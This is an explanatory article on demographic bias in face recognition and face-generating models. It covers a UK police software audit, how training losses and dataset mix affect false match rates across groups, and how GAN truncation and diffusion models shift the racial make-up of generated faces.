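The laboratory used photographs of 401 consenting volunteers, some from agencies for actors and extras and some from the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity, so the results don't depend on someone else's guess. The gallery held about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white women and men. The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who weren't.

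With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a system without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the gallery. The next table shows the results when the testers applied a threshold. The first column of figures is the share of searches that found a person who was in the gallery, and the other two are false alarm rates.

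| | Found at threshold 0.9 | False alarms at 0.8 | False alarms at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false alarm rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The overall figure for Black people hides a difference between women and men that is too large to be chance, although the 9.9% rate for Black women is based on only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points. Black women's scores seem to run high in general, since the software both found them more often than Black men and confused them more often with other people, though the first of these differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

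At a threshold of 0.9, the software gave no false alarms in the test and missed 8.1% of the people it should have found. It may well give some false alarms in use, because the real database is far larger than the test gallery. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, put it at more than 19 million custody photographs, about a hundred times as many. If the software compares faces one by one, the overall false alarm rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would grow to about 20%. This is only a rough guide, because the real database has a different mix of people.

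A false match puts at risk people whose photographs are already in the police gallery. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and gender of these people, assuming that the people in the search photographs had the same mix as people arrested in England and Wales. It looked at the top-ranked candidate in searches for someone who wasn't in the gallery, with a threshold of 0.7. Black women made up 9% of these candidates but, by the laboratory's figures, about 1% of arrests among the six groups. Asian men made up 27% of candidates and about 7% of arrests, and white men made up 29% of candidates and about 69% of arrests.

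The laboratory also stressed that the choice of photographs to search with can affect these candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias does. Black women's share of the false candidates rose from 9% to 37% when it assumed equal numbers of searches from each group. Police decide whom to search for, so an audit of the software covers only part of what determines the result. This audit also left out the officers who review the candidates.

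Wilding and Boffey reported that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a search they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that the ICO had not been told of the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

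The software was also old. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, version 5.5 dates from 2020 and Cognitec had since reached version 5.9. The small differences between groups that the industry cites for the best algorithms help people only if their police force has bought and installed those algorithms.

### Why audits can't trace errors to a dataset

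None of these audits shows which photographs any product learned from. The British test didn't examine Cognitec's training data, and Grother describes NIST's benchmarks as black-box tests that protect developers' intellectual property. That arrangement probably explains why so many companies take part, but it also means that an auditor can't tell whether a recogniser with a high false match rate for West African women learned from purpose-built data, repurposed family photographs or generated faces. The audits therefore can't confirm or refute the worry that repurposing a dataset causes bias.

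An audit that uses sharp portraits, as NIST's tests did, can rule out bad photography as the main source of false matches. But a camera that underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong height for a tall person can cause false non-matches, whatever data the recogniser was trained on. Even a reliable gap between groups may therefore have nothing to do with the training set.

NIST has become more willing to name causes since 2019. Its December 2025 slides attribute unequal false match rates to developers not training on diverse data and not training their algorithms to equalise the rates between groups. Addressing the first cause requires more diverse photographs, while a developer could address the second with the photographs it already has. Measurements of finished products can't show how much each cause contributes, so NIST's explanation relies on its expertise and on research outside its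 own tests.

Buolamwini and Gebru asked companies to publish the demographic make-up of their training and test data. Disclosure would help, but a vendor that reports few darker women in its training set also differs from its competitors in its model, budget and choice of threshold. To isolate the effect of the photographs, researchers have to train the same recogniser several times and change only the mix of faces.

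## Why does the make-up of a training set change who is misidentified?

A recogniser trained on few people from a group learns less about how to tell members of that group apart, so it tends to confuse them with each other. Experiments on real photographs support this explanation, but in most of them, giving every group an equal share of the training set closed only part of the gap in accuracy between groups.

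### What training minimises

During training, a formula known as the loss measures how badly the network sorts the photographs by person, and the software adjusts the network to bring the loss down. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced a loss that researchers still used as a baseline in 2026. For one photograph it is

loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s·cos φⱼ) ) ]

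and training averages it over many photographs. The symbols are:

- θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the "centre" of the person it shows. A centre is a list of 512 numbers in the network's final layer. Each person in the training set has one, and the network learns the centres along with everything else.
- φⱼ is the angle between the same embedding and the centre of some other person *j*. The sum Σⱼ runs over all the other people in the training set.
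- m is the margin, which Deng and colleagues set at 0.5 radians, or about 29°. It treats the photograph as 29° further from its own centre than it really is, so the network has to pull it in closer than a correct answer would require.
- s is a scale factor of 64, which makes the loss react sharply to small differences in angle.

Late in ArcFace training, a photograph typically lies about 30° from its own person's centre. With the margin, its term in the formula is then about e^33. Another person's centre at 90° adds e^0, which is 1, so even ten thousand of them barely change the result. But a single one at 60° adds e^32, which raises the loss from almost nothing to about 0.24. Nearly all of what the network learns about separating people therefore comes from those it already places close together.

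Suppose a training set contains thousands of white men and a dozen Vietnamese women. Each man resembles many others in the set, so the network can reduce the loss only by finding the details that distinguish them. The women have few close matches, so coarse features are enough to tell them apart. They also supply few of the photographs, so mistakes on them hardly affect the average loss. Yucer and colleagues state more generally that the function minimising this kind of loss fits the predominant group in the training data best.

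Once training ends, the developer discards the centres and uses the network on new people. Two Vietnamese women who weren't in the training set will probably get similar embeddings, because the network encodes how they differ from the majority but little of how they differ from each other.

Researchers have seen this crowding in real recognisers. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) plotted the embeddings of 1,200 images from a recogniser trained on CASIA-WebFace. The embeddings separated almost completely by race, although the training labels recorded only identity. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) compared each face with its 128 nearest neighbours in a reference set of 54,000 people. The neighbours of non-Caucasian faces and of women's faces lay closer together than those of Caucasian men. Crowding alone doesn't prove that the training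 mix caused it, since other things could make some faces hard for a network to separate.

### From crowding to false matches

A small difference in scores between groups can produce a large difference in false match rates. Suppose the scores of different-person pairs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the mean is 0 in group A and 0.1 in group B, whose embeddings are closer together. A threshold of 0.4 is four standard deviations above group A's mean and three above group B's. The false match rate is then about 0.00003 for group A and 0.00135 for group B, or about 43 times as high.

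| Threshold | False matches, group A | False matches, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 31,600 | 110 |

These figures are invented, and real scores aren't exactly normal, but the example shows why gaps look so large in systems with strict thresholds. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates. The owner could equalise those rates by giving group B its own threshold of 0.5, but the system would need a recorded or estimated group for each person. The higher threshold would also raise group B's false non-match rate, from 0.1% to 2.3% if its same-person scores average 0.7 with the same spread.

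Two groups can have the same average score for different-person comparisons but different false match rates, because false matches depend on the upper tail of the distribution. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for group A and 0.12 for group B, group B's false match rate at a threshold of 0.4 is about 14 times group A's. *Contamination at the Operating Point* compared people a recogniser had seen in training with people it hadn't. The median different-person scores were practically identical, but the tails differed enough to move the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 by 0.01. At 1 in a million, the shift in threshold alone multiplied the missed matches by about four.

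### The first balanced training sets

Wang and colleagues built Racial Faces in-the-Wild to measure racial bias in face recognition systems. It has separate test sets for faces they classed as Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African, each with about 10,000 images of 2,500 to 3,000 people. The photographs came from MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset that Microsoft later withdrew. Wang and colleagues chose the Asian and Indian celebrities by the nationality listed in an online database. For the other two groups, they estimated race with Face++ software and checked some of the uncertain cases by hand. The groups therefore reflect a mixture of nationality and perceived race.

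The usual test has 6,000 pairs of images per group, half of them showing the same person. Wang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. Four commercial products averaged 90.3% accuracy on the Caucasian pairs and 81.9% on the African ones, so their error rate was nearly twice as high on the African pairs.

They also estimated the racial mix of popular training sets. Caucasian faces made up 84.5% of CASIA-WebFace and 76.3% of MS-Celeb-1M, while Indian faces made up 1.6% and 2.6%. To test the effect of this imbalance, they collected a new training set, Equalizedface, with 3,500 people from each group, and trained the same network on it with the same loss.

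| Trained on | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 92.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Equalizedface | 93.9% | 93.0% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| 7,000 people from the tested group only | 93.7% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

When the racially balanced Equalizedface replaced CASIA-WebFace as the training set, the accuracy gap between Caucasian and African faces shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 2.9, and the gap between Caucasian and Asian faces from 8.2 to 3.3. This is good evidence that the mix matters, but the two sets also differ in other ways. Equalizedface has 14,000 people against about 10,000 in CASIA-WebFace. Accuracy rose even on Caucasian faces, although Equalizedface contains far fewer of them, so the new photographs must have been better for training in some other way too.

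The last row suggests that a recogniser learns to tell people in one group apart partly from the faces of other groups. Doubling the number of African people and dropping everyone else made no difference to accuracy on African faces, and for Indian faces it lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the groups share basic facial features, so training on each group helps with the others.

RFW's origin also causes a problem for later studies. Many recognisers were trained on MS-Celeb-1M or cleaned versions of it, so their training data may include people in the test. *Contamination at the Operating Point* shows how much this overlap can inflate measured accuracy. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, one large model missed about 14 times as many same-person pairs once the test excluded people from its training set.

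### Skewed sets that did better than balanced ones

By 2020 researchers were questioning the obvious remedy, balanced training data. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) built 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, a larger successor to Equalizedface with 7,000 people per group. Each set had 90,000 images of 5,000 people, so only the racial mix changed. They trained an ArcFace recogniser on each set, tested it on RFW, and measured bias as the variance of accuracy across the four groups.

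| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |

The skewed mix was fairer by this measure, with the same average accuracy of about 75%, but about two thirds of the improvement came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces. The measure is also noisy. When about 80 of the 5,000 people in the skewed mix were Indian instead of African, the variance rose from 8.2 to 12.2. Such a small change in the data is very unlikely to have had so large a real effect.

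Larger changes are more convincing. The variance was 9.4 with 40% African faces and 20% from each other group, but 16.5 with 40% Caucasian faces. So the mix does affect fairness, even if an equal split isn't the fairest.

An ArcFace recogniser trained only on African faces scored 85.5% on African faces, its best result for any group, and 82.4% on Caucasian faces. One trained only on Caucasian faces scored 71.5% on African faces. This counts against the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that some races are inherently harder to recognise, although the test pairs for different groups may not be equally difficult.

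A recogniser trained only on Asian faces performed poorly on every group, and scored lower on Asian faces (71.8%) than recognisers trained only on African (75.0%) or only on Caucasian (76.4%) faces. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that the Asian and Indian faces fill much more of the picture in the training set than in the test set. Even when two groups have equal numbers of photographs, one group's can be less useful for training.

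One study compared two ways of adding 12,500 images for one group. Adding five more images of each existing person nearly always raised accuracy more than adding new people. This matters for a repurposed dataset such as FFHQ, because a count of faces by group doesn't show how many pictures there are of each person.

*The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (Kolla, 2022) tested 16 training mixes and concluded that a uniform mix of races doesn't guarantee an unbiased recogniser, and that the quality of the face images is crucial.

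### Men, women and the limits of balance

Face recognition systems are usually less accurate for women. According to the review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), some researchers had attributed this to the larger number of men in training sets. If so, balancing the sets should remove most of the gap. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested this idea in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* with 42 training runs, covering two datasets, three loss functions and seven mixes of men and women.

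Training on equal numbers of men and women still gave higher accuracy for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the best dataset and loss, the smallest gap came from a set that was 75% female. (The abstract reverses this, but the paper's results and conclusion agree on it.) On one test of Caucasian faces, moving from 50% to 75% women narrowed the gap from 1.8 points to 1.0, mostly because men's accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. Women's accuracy rose by only 0.1.

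The recogniser was more accurate still for women when the researchers trained it on the whole dataset, which had more than twice as many men as women. It accepted 99.4% of women's same-person pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, compared with 99.1% when they had removed men until the numbers were equal. Discarding photographs is an easy way to balance a dataset, but it can reduce accuracy for the group it is meant to help.

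### What a shared threshold reveals

These older studies measured accuracy, which can hide false matches, the errors that matter most. The usual RFW test chooses the best threshold for each group separately, whereas most real systems use one threshold for everybody. The test can therefore cancel out the shift in scores between groups that produces false matches in those systems.

Bultygov and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on Glint360K, a large dataset without racial balance. It scored 99.5% on Asian pairs in the usual test, its best result for any group. They then compared all the different-person pairs within each group, about 50 million per group, using a single threshold that gave one false match per thousand Caucasian pairs. At that threshold, Asian faces had 7.7 times as many false matches as Caucasian faces.

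| False match rate, as a multiple of the Caucasian rate | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glint360K (large, unbalanced) | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| BUPT-Balancedface (balanced) | 6.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Both recognisers used the same type of network and loss. Balanced training removed most of the excess for Asian faces but much less of it for African faces. The datasets differ in size and source as well as balance, so the table can't show how much of the change is due to balance alone.

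Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, also used one threshold for all groups and advised others to stop reporting accuracy at separate thresholds. They measured the inequality of false match rates on a scale from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group has all the false matches. On the Balanced Faces in the Wild test, ArcFace scored 0.44 after balanced training and 0.82 after training on a larger, unbalanced set.

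On RFW, both recognisers scored 0.64. The paper's RFW scores move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if eleven false matches were shared among four groups. In that case, a single pair of photographs could shift a score by a whole step, so we can learn little from a tie on RFW. The result from Balanced Faces in the Wild is therefore more useful, and it supports balancing the training set.

One reason balance falls short may be that the categories are too coarse. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) replaced group labels with continuous ones and found that datasets with equal numbers in each category were still unbalanced. It argues that photographs within a group don't all contribute equally to recognising that group's members. For instance, a set with 7,000 "Asian" people could contain very few from Vietnam.

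### Hair, light and wrong labels

Some unequal errors have little to do with how many people from each group are in the training set. Hair can cover part of a face, and a change of hairstyle can make two photographs of one woman look less alike. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) cites several studies of this, including *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*. Hair doesn't seem to explain everything, since Albiero and colleagues had earlier found that recognisers were better at telling men apart than at telling women apart, even after controlling for makeup, hair over the forehead, pose and expression. Hair may also contribute to crowding, since Bultygov and colleagues found that a face's nearest neighbours often shared its hairstyle and expression as well as its race.

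Lighting mainly affects the scores for pairs of photos of the same person. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) studied the brightness of facial skin in photographs of African-American and Caucasian women. Choosing pairs with nearly equal brightness, or leaving out pictures that seemed overexposed, reduced the performance gap between the two groups by roughly 30% to 58%. Photography alone therefore has a large effect on false non-matches, but the widest gaps NIST found were in false matches.

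Software that checks picture quality could add its own bias if it rejected good photographs of some groups more often. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) examined every measure in the international standard for face image quality and found no clear bias in most of them, but two varied considerably with skin tone.

Identity labels may also be less accurate for some groups. When Deng and colleagues cleaned MS-Celeb-1M, they hired annotators for specific ethnic groups, because people find it hard to judge borderline pictures of faces they aren't familiar with. A dataset whose makers skipped this step may have more wrong labels for the groups its annotators knew least. Wrong labels teach the network to treat different people as the same person, and Albiero and colleagues suspect that margin-based losses like ArcFace are especially sensitive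 to them. None of these studies measured whether label errors differ by group, so this is only a plausible cause.

### The network and the training method

Developers can also get different levels of bias from the same photographs, depending on the network they train. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* that bias is partly inherent in a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. They searched automatically for better designs and found some that, on accuracy and fairness together, beat other high-performing designs and existing methods for reducing bias. They tested these designs on VGGFace2 and on CelebA, the attribute dataset, which they describe as one of the two most widely used datasets for face identification.

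Bigger networks aren't necessarily fairer. Linghu and colleagues doubled the depth of their ArcFace network from 50 to 100 layers and trained it on the same balanced data. By the usual measures it improved, since average accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) rose and accuracy varied less between groups. But inequality in false matches increased from 0.64 to 0.88 on RFW and from 0.44 to 0.64 on Balanced Faces in the Wild.

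To reduce the crowding directly, they then added a loss term that pushed each training photograph's embedding away from those of the ten most similar strangers from the same group in the batch. This reduced the deeper network's inequality on Balanced Faces in the Wild from 0.64 to 0.34 without adding photographs. The method needs group labels during training, which most large datasets lack.

Bultygov and colleagues corrected the trained network's scores without changing the network. Their method lowers the similarity score of two faces if both sit in crowded regions, as judged by their neighbours in a reference set. With the Glint360K recogniser, the false match rate for African faces fell from 8.8 times the Caucasian rate to 0.9 times, and accuracy stayed about the same. For Asian faces it fell from 7.7 times to 0.4 times, so the correction overshot. The method worked well only when the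 reference set had equal numbers of people from each race and gender, so it still depends on having enough faces from every group.

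## Does a generator repeat the imbalance of the photographs it learned from?

A developer who trains a recogniser on real photographs can count the people in each group, but the mix in a set of generated faces depends on the generator. That mix may differ from the one in the generator's own training set, which is often FFHQ. Experiments suggest that a good generator roughly reproduces the racial mix of its training photographs. However, a common setting that makes generated faces look better can remove a small group almost entirely.

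### How a generator learns and produces faces

StyleGAN, the generator that NVIDIA introduced with FFHQ, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator mistakes more of its pictures for real ones. Neither of StyleGAN's networks receives any information about a person's race, gender or age.

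In the generator that Karras and colleagues describe, each face starts as a list of 512 random numbers, called z. A small network converts z into another list of 512 numbers, called w, and a larger network uses w to build the picture, starting at 4×4 pixels and ending at 1024×1024. The numbers in w control features such as pose, face shape and colouring, while extra random noise determines the placement of individual hairs and freckles. Each new z gives a new face, so the share of Black faces in the output is the share of random draws that the generator turns into Black faces.

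In theory, with unlimited photographs, training time and network capacity, each group's share of the generated faces would match its share of the training set. In practice, GANs often suffer from mode collapse, producing only some of the kinds of picture in their training data. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020) explains that this threatens small groups most. The generator improves only through feedback from the discriminator, the network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, and it gets little feedback on faces that rarely come up.

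### Why better-looking faces are more alike

Developers can change the mix again after training, through a setting called truncation. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) introduced it as a way to get better individual pictures in exchange for less variety. Karras and colleagues adapted it to w:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of w over many random draws, and ψ (psi) is a number the developer chooses, normally between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the face's distance from the average, and the formula keeps only the fraction ψ of it. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0.5 every face moves halfway to the average, so any two faces are also half as far apart. At ψ = 0 every draw gives essentially the same picture, the average face of the dataset.

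Truncation improves the pictures because a generator is trained on few unusual faces and tends to produce them badly. Karras and colleagues used ψ = 0.7 in the coarser layers for their showcase pictures but calculated their quality scores without truncation, so the faces shown in the paper are less varied than the ones scored. They also found that a negative ψ produces an "anti-face", which often has the opposite age, colouring, hair length and gender. This suggests that the average face has a particular look in these respects, and truncation moves every other face towards it.

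Suppose, as a simplification, that a face belongs to a small group only if a single number is above a certain cut-off, and that this number follows a normal distribution with an average of 0. Truncation shrinks every face's number but leaves the cut-off unchanged.

| ψ | Group with 4% of faces | Group with 20% | Group with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no truncation) | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 13% | 50% |
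| 0.5 | 0.02% | 4.6% | 50% |

A real generator uses 512 numbers and has no such clean cut-off, but the example shows why the smallest groups lose the largest part of their share. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) describes a similar effect in paintings, where ordinary truncation gradually removed the flowers from requested flower paintings because each kind of picture has its own average. The paper solved this by truncating towards the average of the requested kind. A developer could do the same for demographic groups, but only with a generator that can produce a requested group.

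### An experiment with controlled mixtures

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues tested how a generator's output depends on the racial mix of its training data in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022). They first asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label 1,000 random FFHQ photographs by perceived race. Three workers labelled each photograph as white, Black, neither, or impossible to determine. By these labels, FFHQ was 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither.

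They drew three training sets of 12,000 pictures each from FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 photographs labelled by race, gender and age. One set had 80% Black and 20% white faces, one had 50% of each, and one had 20% Black and 80% white faces. They then trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN, on each set. The workers labelled 1,000 faces from each of these three generators and 1,000 from a generator trained on FFHQ.

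Without truncation, the balance between Black and white faces in all four training sets was within the margin of error of the generated faces. This is good evidence against a large distortion, but weaker evidence for very small groups, because the FFHQ comparison left out everyone the workers labelled as neither Black nor white. If about 730 faces remained and about 5.5% of them were Black, the margin of error was about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest loss of Black faces.

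Truncation had a much larger effect. Black faces fell from 4% to 0% of the FFHQ generator's output at ψ = 0.5, while the share of white faces rose. To check this on a larger scale, Maluleke and colleagues trained a classifier, which was 84% accurate, to label 110,000 generated faces at eleven levels of truncation. Truncation increased the share of whichever group was in the majority, so the generator trained on 80% Black faces produced an even larger majority of Black faces. They concluded that a well-balanced training set can reduce the problem.

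The workers also compared pairs of pictures and chose the one more likely to be fake. They chose the untruncated face over the one generated at ψ = 0.5 in 58.7% of comparisons. A developer who tunes a generator for realism alone therefore has a reason to choose a setting that removes Black faces.

The comparisons suggested that a group's faces look more realistic when the training set contains more of them. The 25 best-ranked white faces all came from the two generators whose training sets were at least half white. The evidence is thin, since the three generators contributed about equally to the top 500, and their automatic quality scores barely differed (5.60, 5.63 and 5.68).

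Workers also rated generated white faces as more realistic than generated Black faces, whichever generator produced them. Maluleke and colleagues then repeated the test with real photographs from FairFace, and workers again preferred the white faces, in 55.2% of 1,700 comparisons, so the generator can't be the only cause. The photographs of Black people may have been of lower quality, or the workers, whose race nobody recorded, may have found faces of their own group more convincing.

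### Is FFHQ 4% Black or 10.7%?

The 4% is far below the 10.7% that Huber and colleagues obtained for FFHQ with an automatic classifier. Chance can't explain the difference, because a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of only about 1.2 points around 4%. The misprint in Huber and colleagues' figures probably doesn't explain it either. They give 14.85% for both Asian and Indian faces, but the four groups would add up to 100% if the Indian figure were about 7.6%.

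The two counts more likely differ because they used different categories. Huber and colleagues' classifier had to label every face as Black, Asian, white or Indian. Maluleke and colleagues' workers could choose "neither", and did so for more than a quarter of the photographs. The classifier had to give one of its four labels to people the workers would have put in "neither", such as those with Latin American or Middle Eastern ancestry, and it probably labelled some of them Black.

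Errors also inflate the count of a small group, because there are many more people outside the group to mislabel. The classifier was about 91% accurate on its test images. If 4% of faces are Black, and the classifier recognises 91% of them but wrongly labels 3% of all other faces as Black, it would label about 6.5% of all faces as Black. Its accuracy on FFHQ may be lower, since its test images came from a different dataset.

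People also disagree about race labels. When Maluleke and colleagues had workers relabel 1,000 FairFace photographs, the new labels matched the originals only 76% of the time, although confusion between Black and white was the least common kind. So neither figure for FFHQ is the true one, and a count of generated faces means little unless the same method was also used to count the training photographs. By both methods, FFHQ is about two thirds white.

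NVIDIA's documentation gives no such percentages. Its entry for the *StyleGAN2 pretrained models* lists only one measure against unwanted bias, the use of FFHQ, with its "different ages and races". A dataset can include many races and still contain few people from some of them.

### When generators made the imbalance worse

Jain and colleagues found that generators exaggerate an imbalance even without truncation. They collected 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at American universities, most of them white men, and trained several GANs on them. Workers then judged whether each face was white or non-white, and whether its features were mostly masculine or feminine.

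*Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023) examines diffusion models, which have replaced GANs in many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it produces a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. Perera and Patel trained one model on all of FFHQ and another on the 28,760 FairFace photographs labelled Black or white.

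| Study | Generator and training photographs | Group | Share in training | Share in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | DCGAN, professors | Non-white | 24% | 1.3% |
| Jain and colleagues | ProGAN, professors | Non-white | 24% | 11.3% |
| Jain and colleagues | DCGAN, professors | Feminine features | 20% | 6.7% |
| Perera and Patel | Diffusion, FairFace | Black | 42.5% | 34% |
| Perera and Patel | Diffusion, FairFace | Female | 48.6% | 46% |
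| Perera and Patel | Diffusion, FFHQ | Female | 55.3% | 58% |

The drop to 1.3% is large but rests on few pictures. Jain and colleagues' percentages and significance tests imply that workers labelled 50 original photographs and 150 generated ones, so 1.3% is two faces. But a fall from 12 in 50 to 2 in 150 is very unlikely to be chance. DCGAN was an old, simple design that produced pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. ProGAN, a more advanced design and the forerunner of StyleGAN, cut the share of non-white faces by about half and did not significantly change the gender balance.

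Perera and Patel found smaller shifts, which didn't always favour the majority by much. The male majority in FairFace and the female majority in FFHQ both grew in the generated faces. But when the researchers trained diffusion models on balanced subsets of FFHQ, the output was mostly female with 300 or 10,000 photographs and mostly male with 1,000. GANs trained on larger balanced subsets stayed closer to an even mix. Perera and Patel took the training shares from the datasets' labels and the output shares from a classifier, so any error by the classifier looks like a change in the mix. Their race classifier was 97% accurate on real photographs, so its errors could account for only part of the 8.5-point fall in Black faces, unless it was much less accurate on generated faces.

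In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CelebA and used the same classifier on real pictures and 10,000 generated faces to count how often each attribute appeared. For clear-cut attributes, such as "Male" and "Eyeglasses", the share differed between real and generated pictures by an average of only 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that come in degrees, such as "Young" and "Big Nose", it differed by at least 3.25 points.

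They traced the difference largely to the classifier. A slight change in the generated faces flips many age labels, because many faces are on the borderline between young and not young, but it flips few eyeglasses labels, because it is usually clear whether a face has eyeglasses. Perceived race probably behaves like age for some categories and like eyeglasses for others, which is another reason to distrust small differences between counts.

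Zhang and colleagues also found larger shifts in a smaller diffusion model and in BigGAN, a GAN whose pictures were similar in quality to the large diffusion model's. Perera and Patel had used a lighter version of the same kind of diffusion model and far fewer photographs for the FairFace test, which may be why they found more amplification. The model with the best image quality scores didn't necessarily have the smallest shift, so a developer has to measure the demographic mix separately.

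These results are more reassuring for large groups than for small ones. A drop of 0.71 percentage points would hardly matter to a group that makes up half of the faces, but a group with 4% would lose more than a sixth of its share. CelebA has no labels for race, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test racial imbalance directly.

They also left out guidance, a setting that most modern text-to-image systems use to make pictures match the request more closely. Guidance reduces variety, much as truncation does, and Maluleke and colleagues had already suggested testing whether it has the same effect on race. The evidence conflicts for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system. According to Zhang and colleagues, one study found that it amplified bias in its training data, while another attributed most of the change to differences between the training captions and users' requests.

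Some newer generators start from a photograph of a particular person and produce more pictures of them, which makes these generators appealing for building recognition datasets. A group can have enough faces in such a dataset and still suffer if the generator changes those faces too much. *SynthFaces* (2026) measured how closely such a system's output resembled the original person across age and race groups. Further training on a balanced set of generated faces made the resemblance stronger and more even across groups.

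### Blurred photographs and invented faces

A generator's imbalance can also affect software that sharpens photographs. In June 2020 an online tool called Face Depixelizer turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man, as Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reported. The machine learning engineer Robert Osazuwa Ness then tried photographs of himself and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Both results looked more like white people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures.

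The tool used *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a method from Duke University. It searches the faces that a version of StyleGAN trained on FFHQ can produce until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. It doesn't sharpen the blurred picture itself. A 16×16 picture has so little detail that a great many different faces match it. The program returns whichever one it finds, and the result can look very convincing. Raters gave its faces an average of 3.60 out of 5 for quality, against 3.74 for the original photographs.

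After the criticism, Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper. They tested whether the program failed to find matches for some groups, using 100 FairFace photographs per subgroup. It found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and between 87.0% and 90.2% of faces in the other five groups. These differences are too small to explain the results, and white faces had the second-lowest rate. But the test measured only whether the program found a face, so a white face returned for a Black person counted as a success. Menon and colleagues didn't report how often the perceived race changed, which people had asked about after seeing the Obama picture.

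They also tried searching a different region and starting from many random points, but neither seemed to help. They concluded that the main source was StyleGAN, which produces white faces far more often than others. They cited an earlier analysis by Salminen and colleagues, who had found that 72.6% of the faces it generated were white and 10.1% were Black.

The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search method instead. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, he used the same StyleGAN model and got more non-white faces from the Obama picture by starting the search from different random points. This conflicts with Menon and colleagues' test of random starting points, although Klingemann cautioned against judging an algorithm from a few samples. Both explanations could be partly right. StyleGAN can evidently produce non-white faces that match the picture, but a search that stops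 at the first match will usually find the kind of face that the generator produces most.

Menon and colleagues hadn't seen any of this in their original tests. They had used CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution celebrity dataset that they later noted is almost 90% white, and the program never failed on it. Their revised documentation describes the face version as an art project and "not suitable for facial recognition/identification", because it invents people who don't exist.

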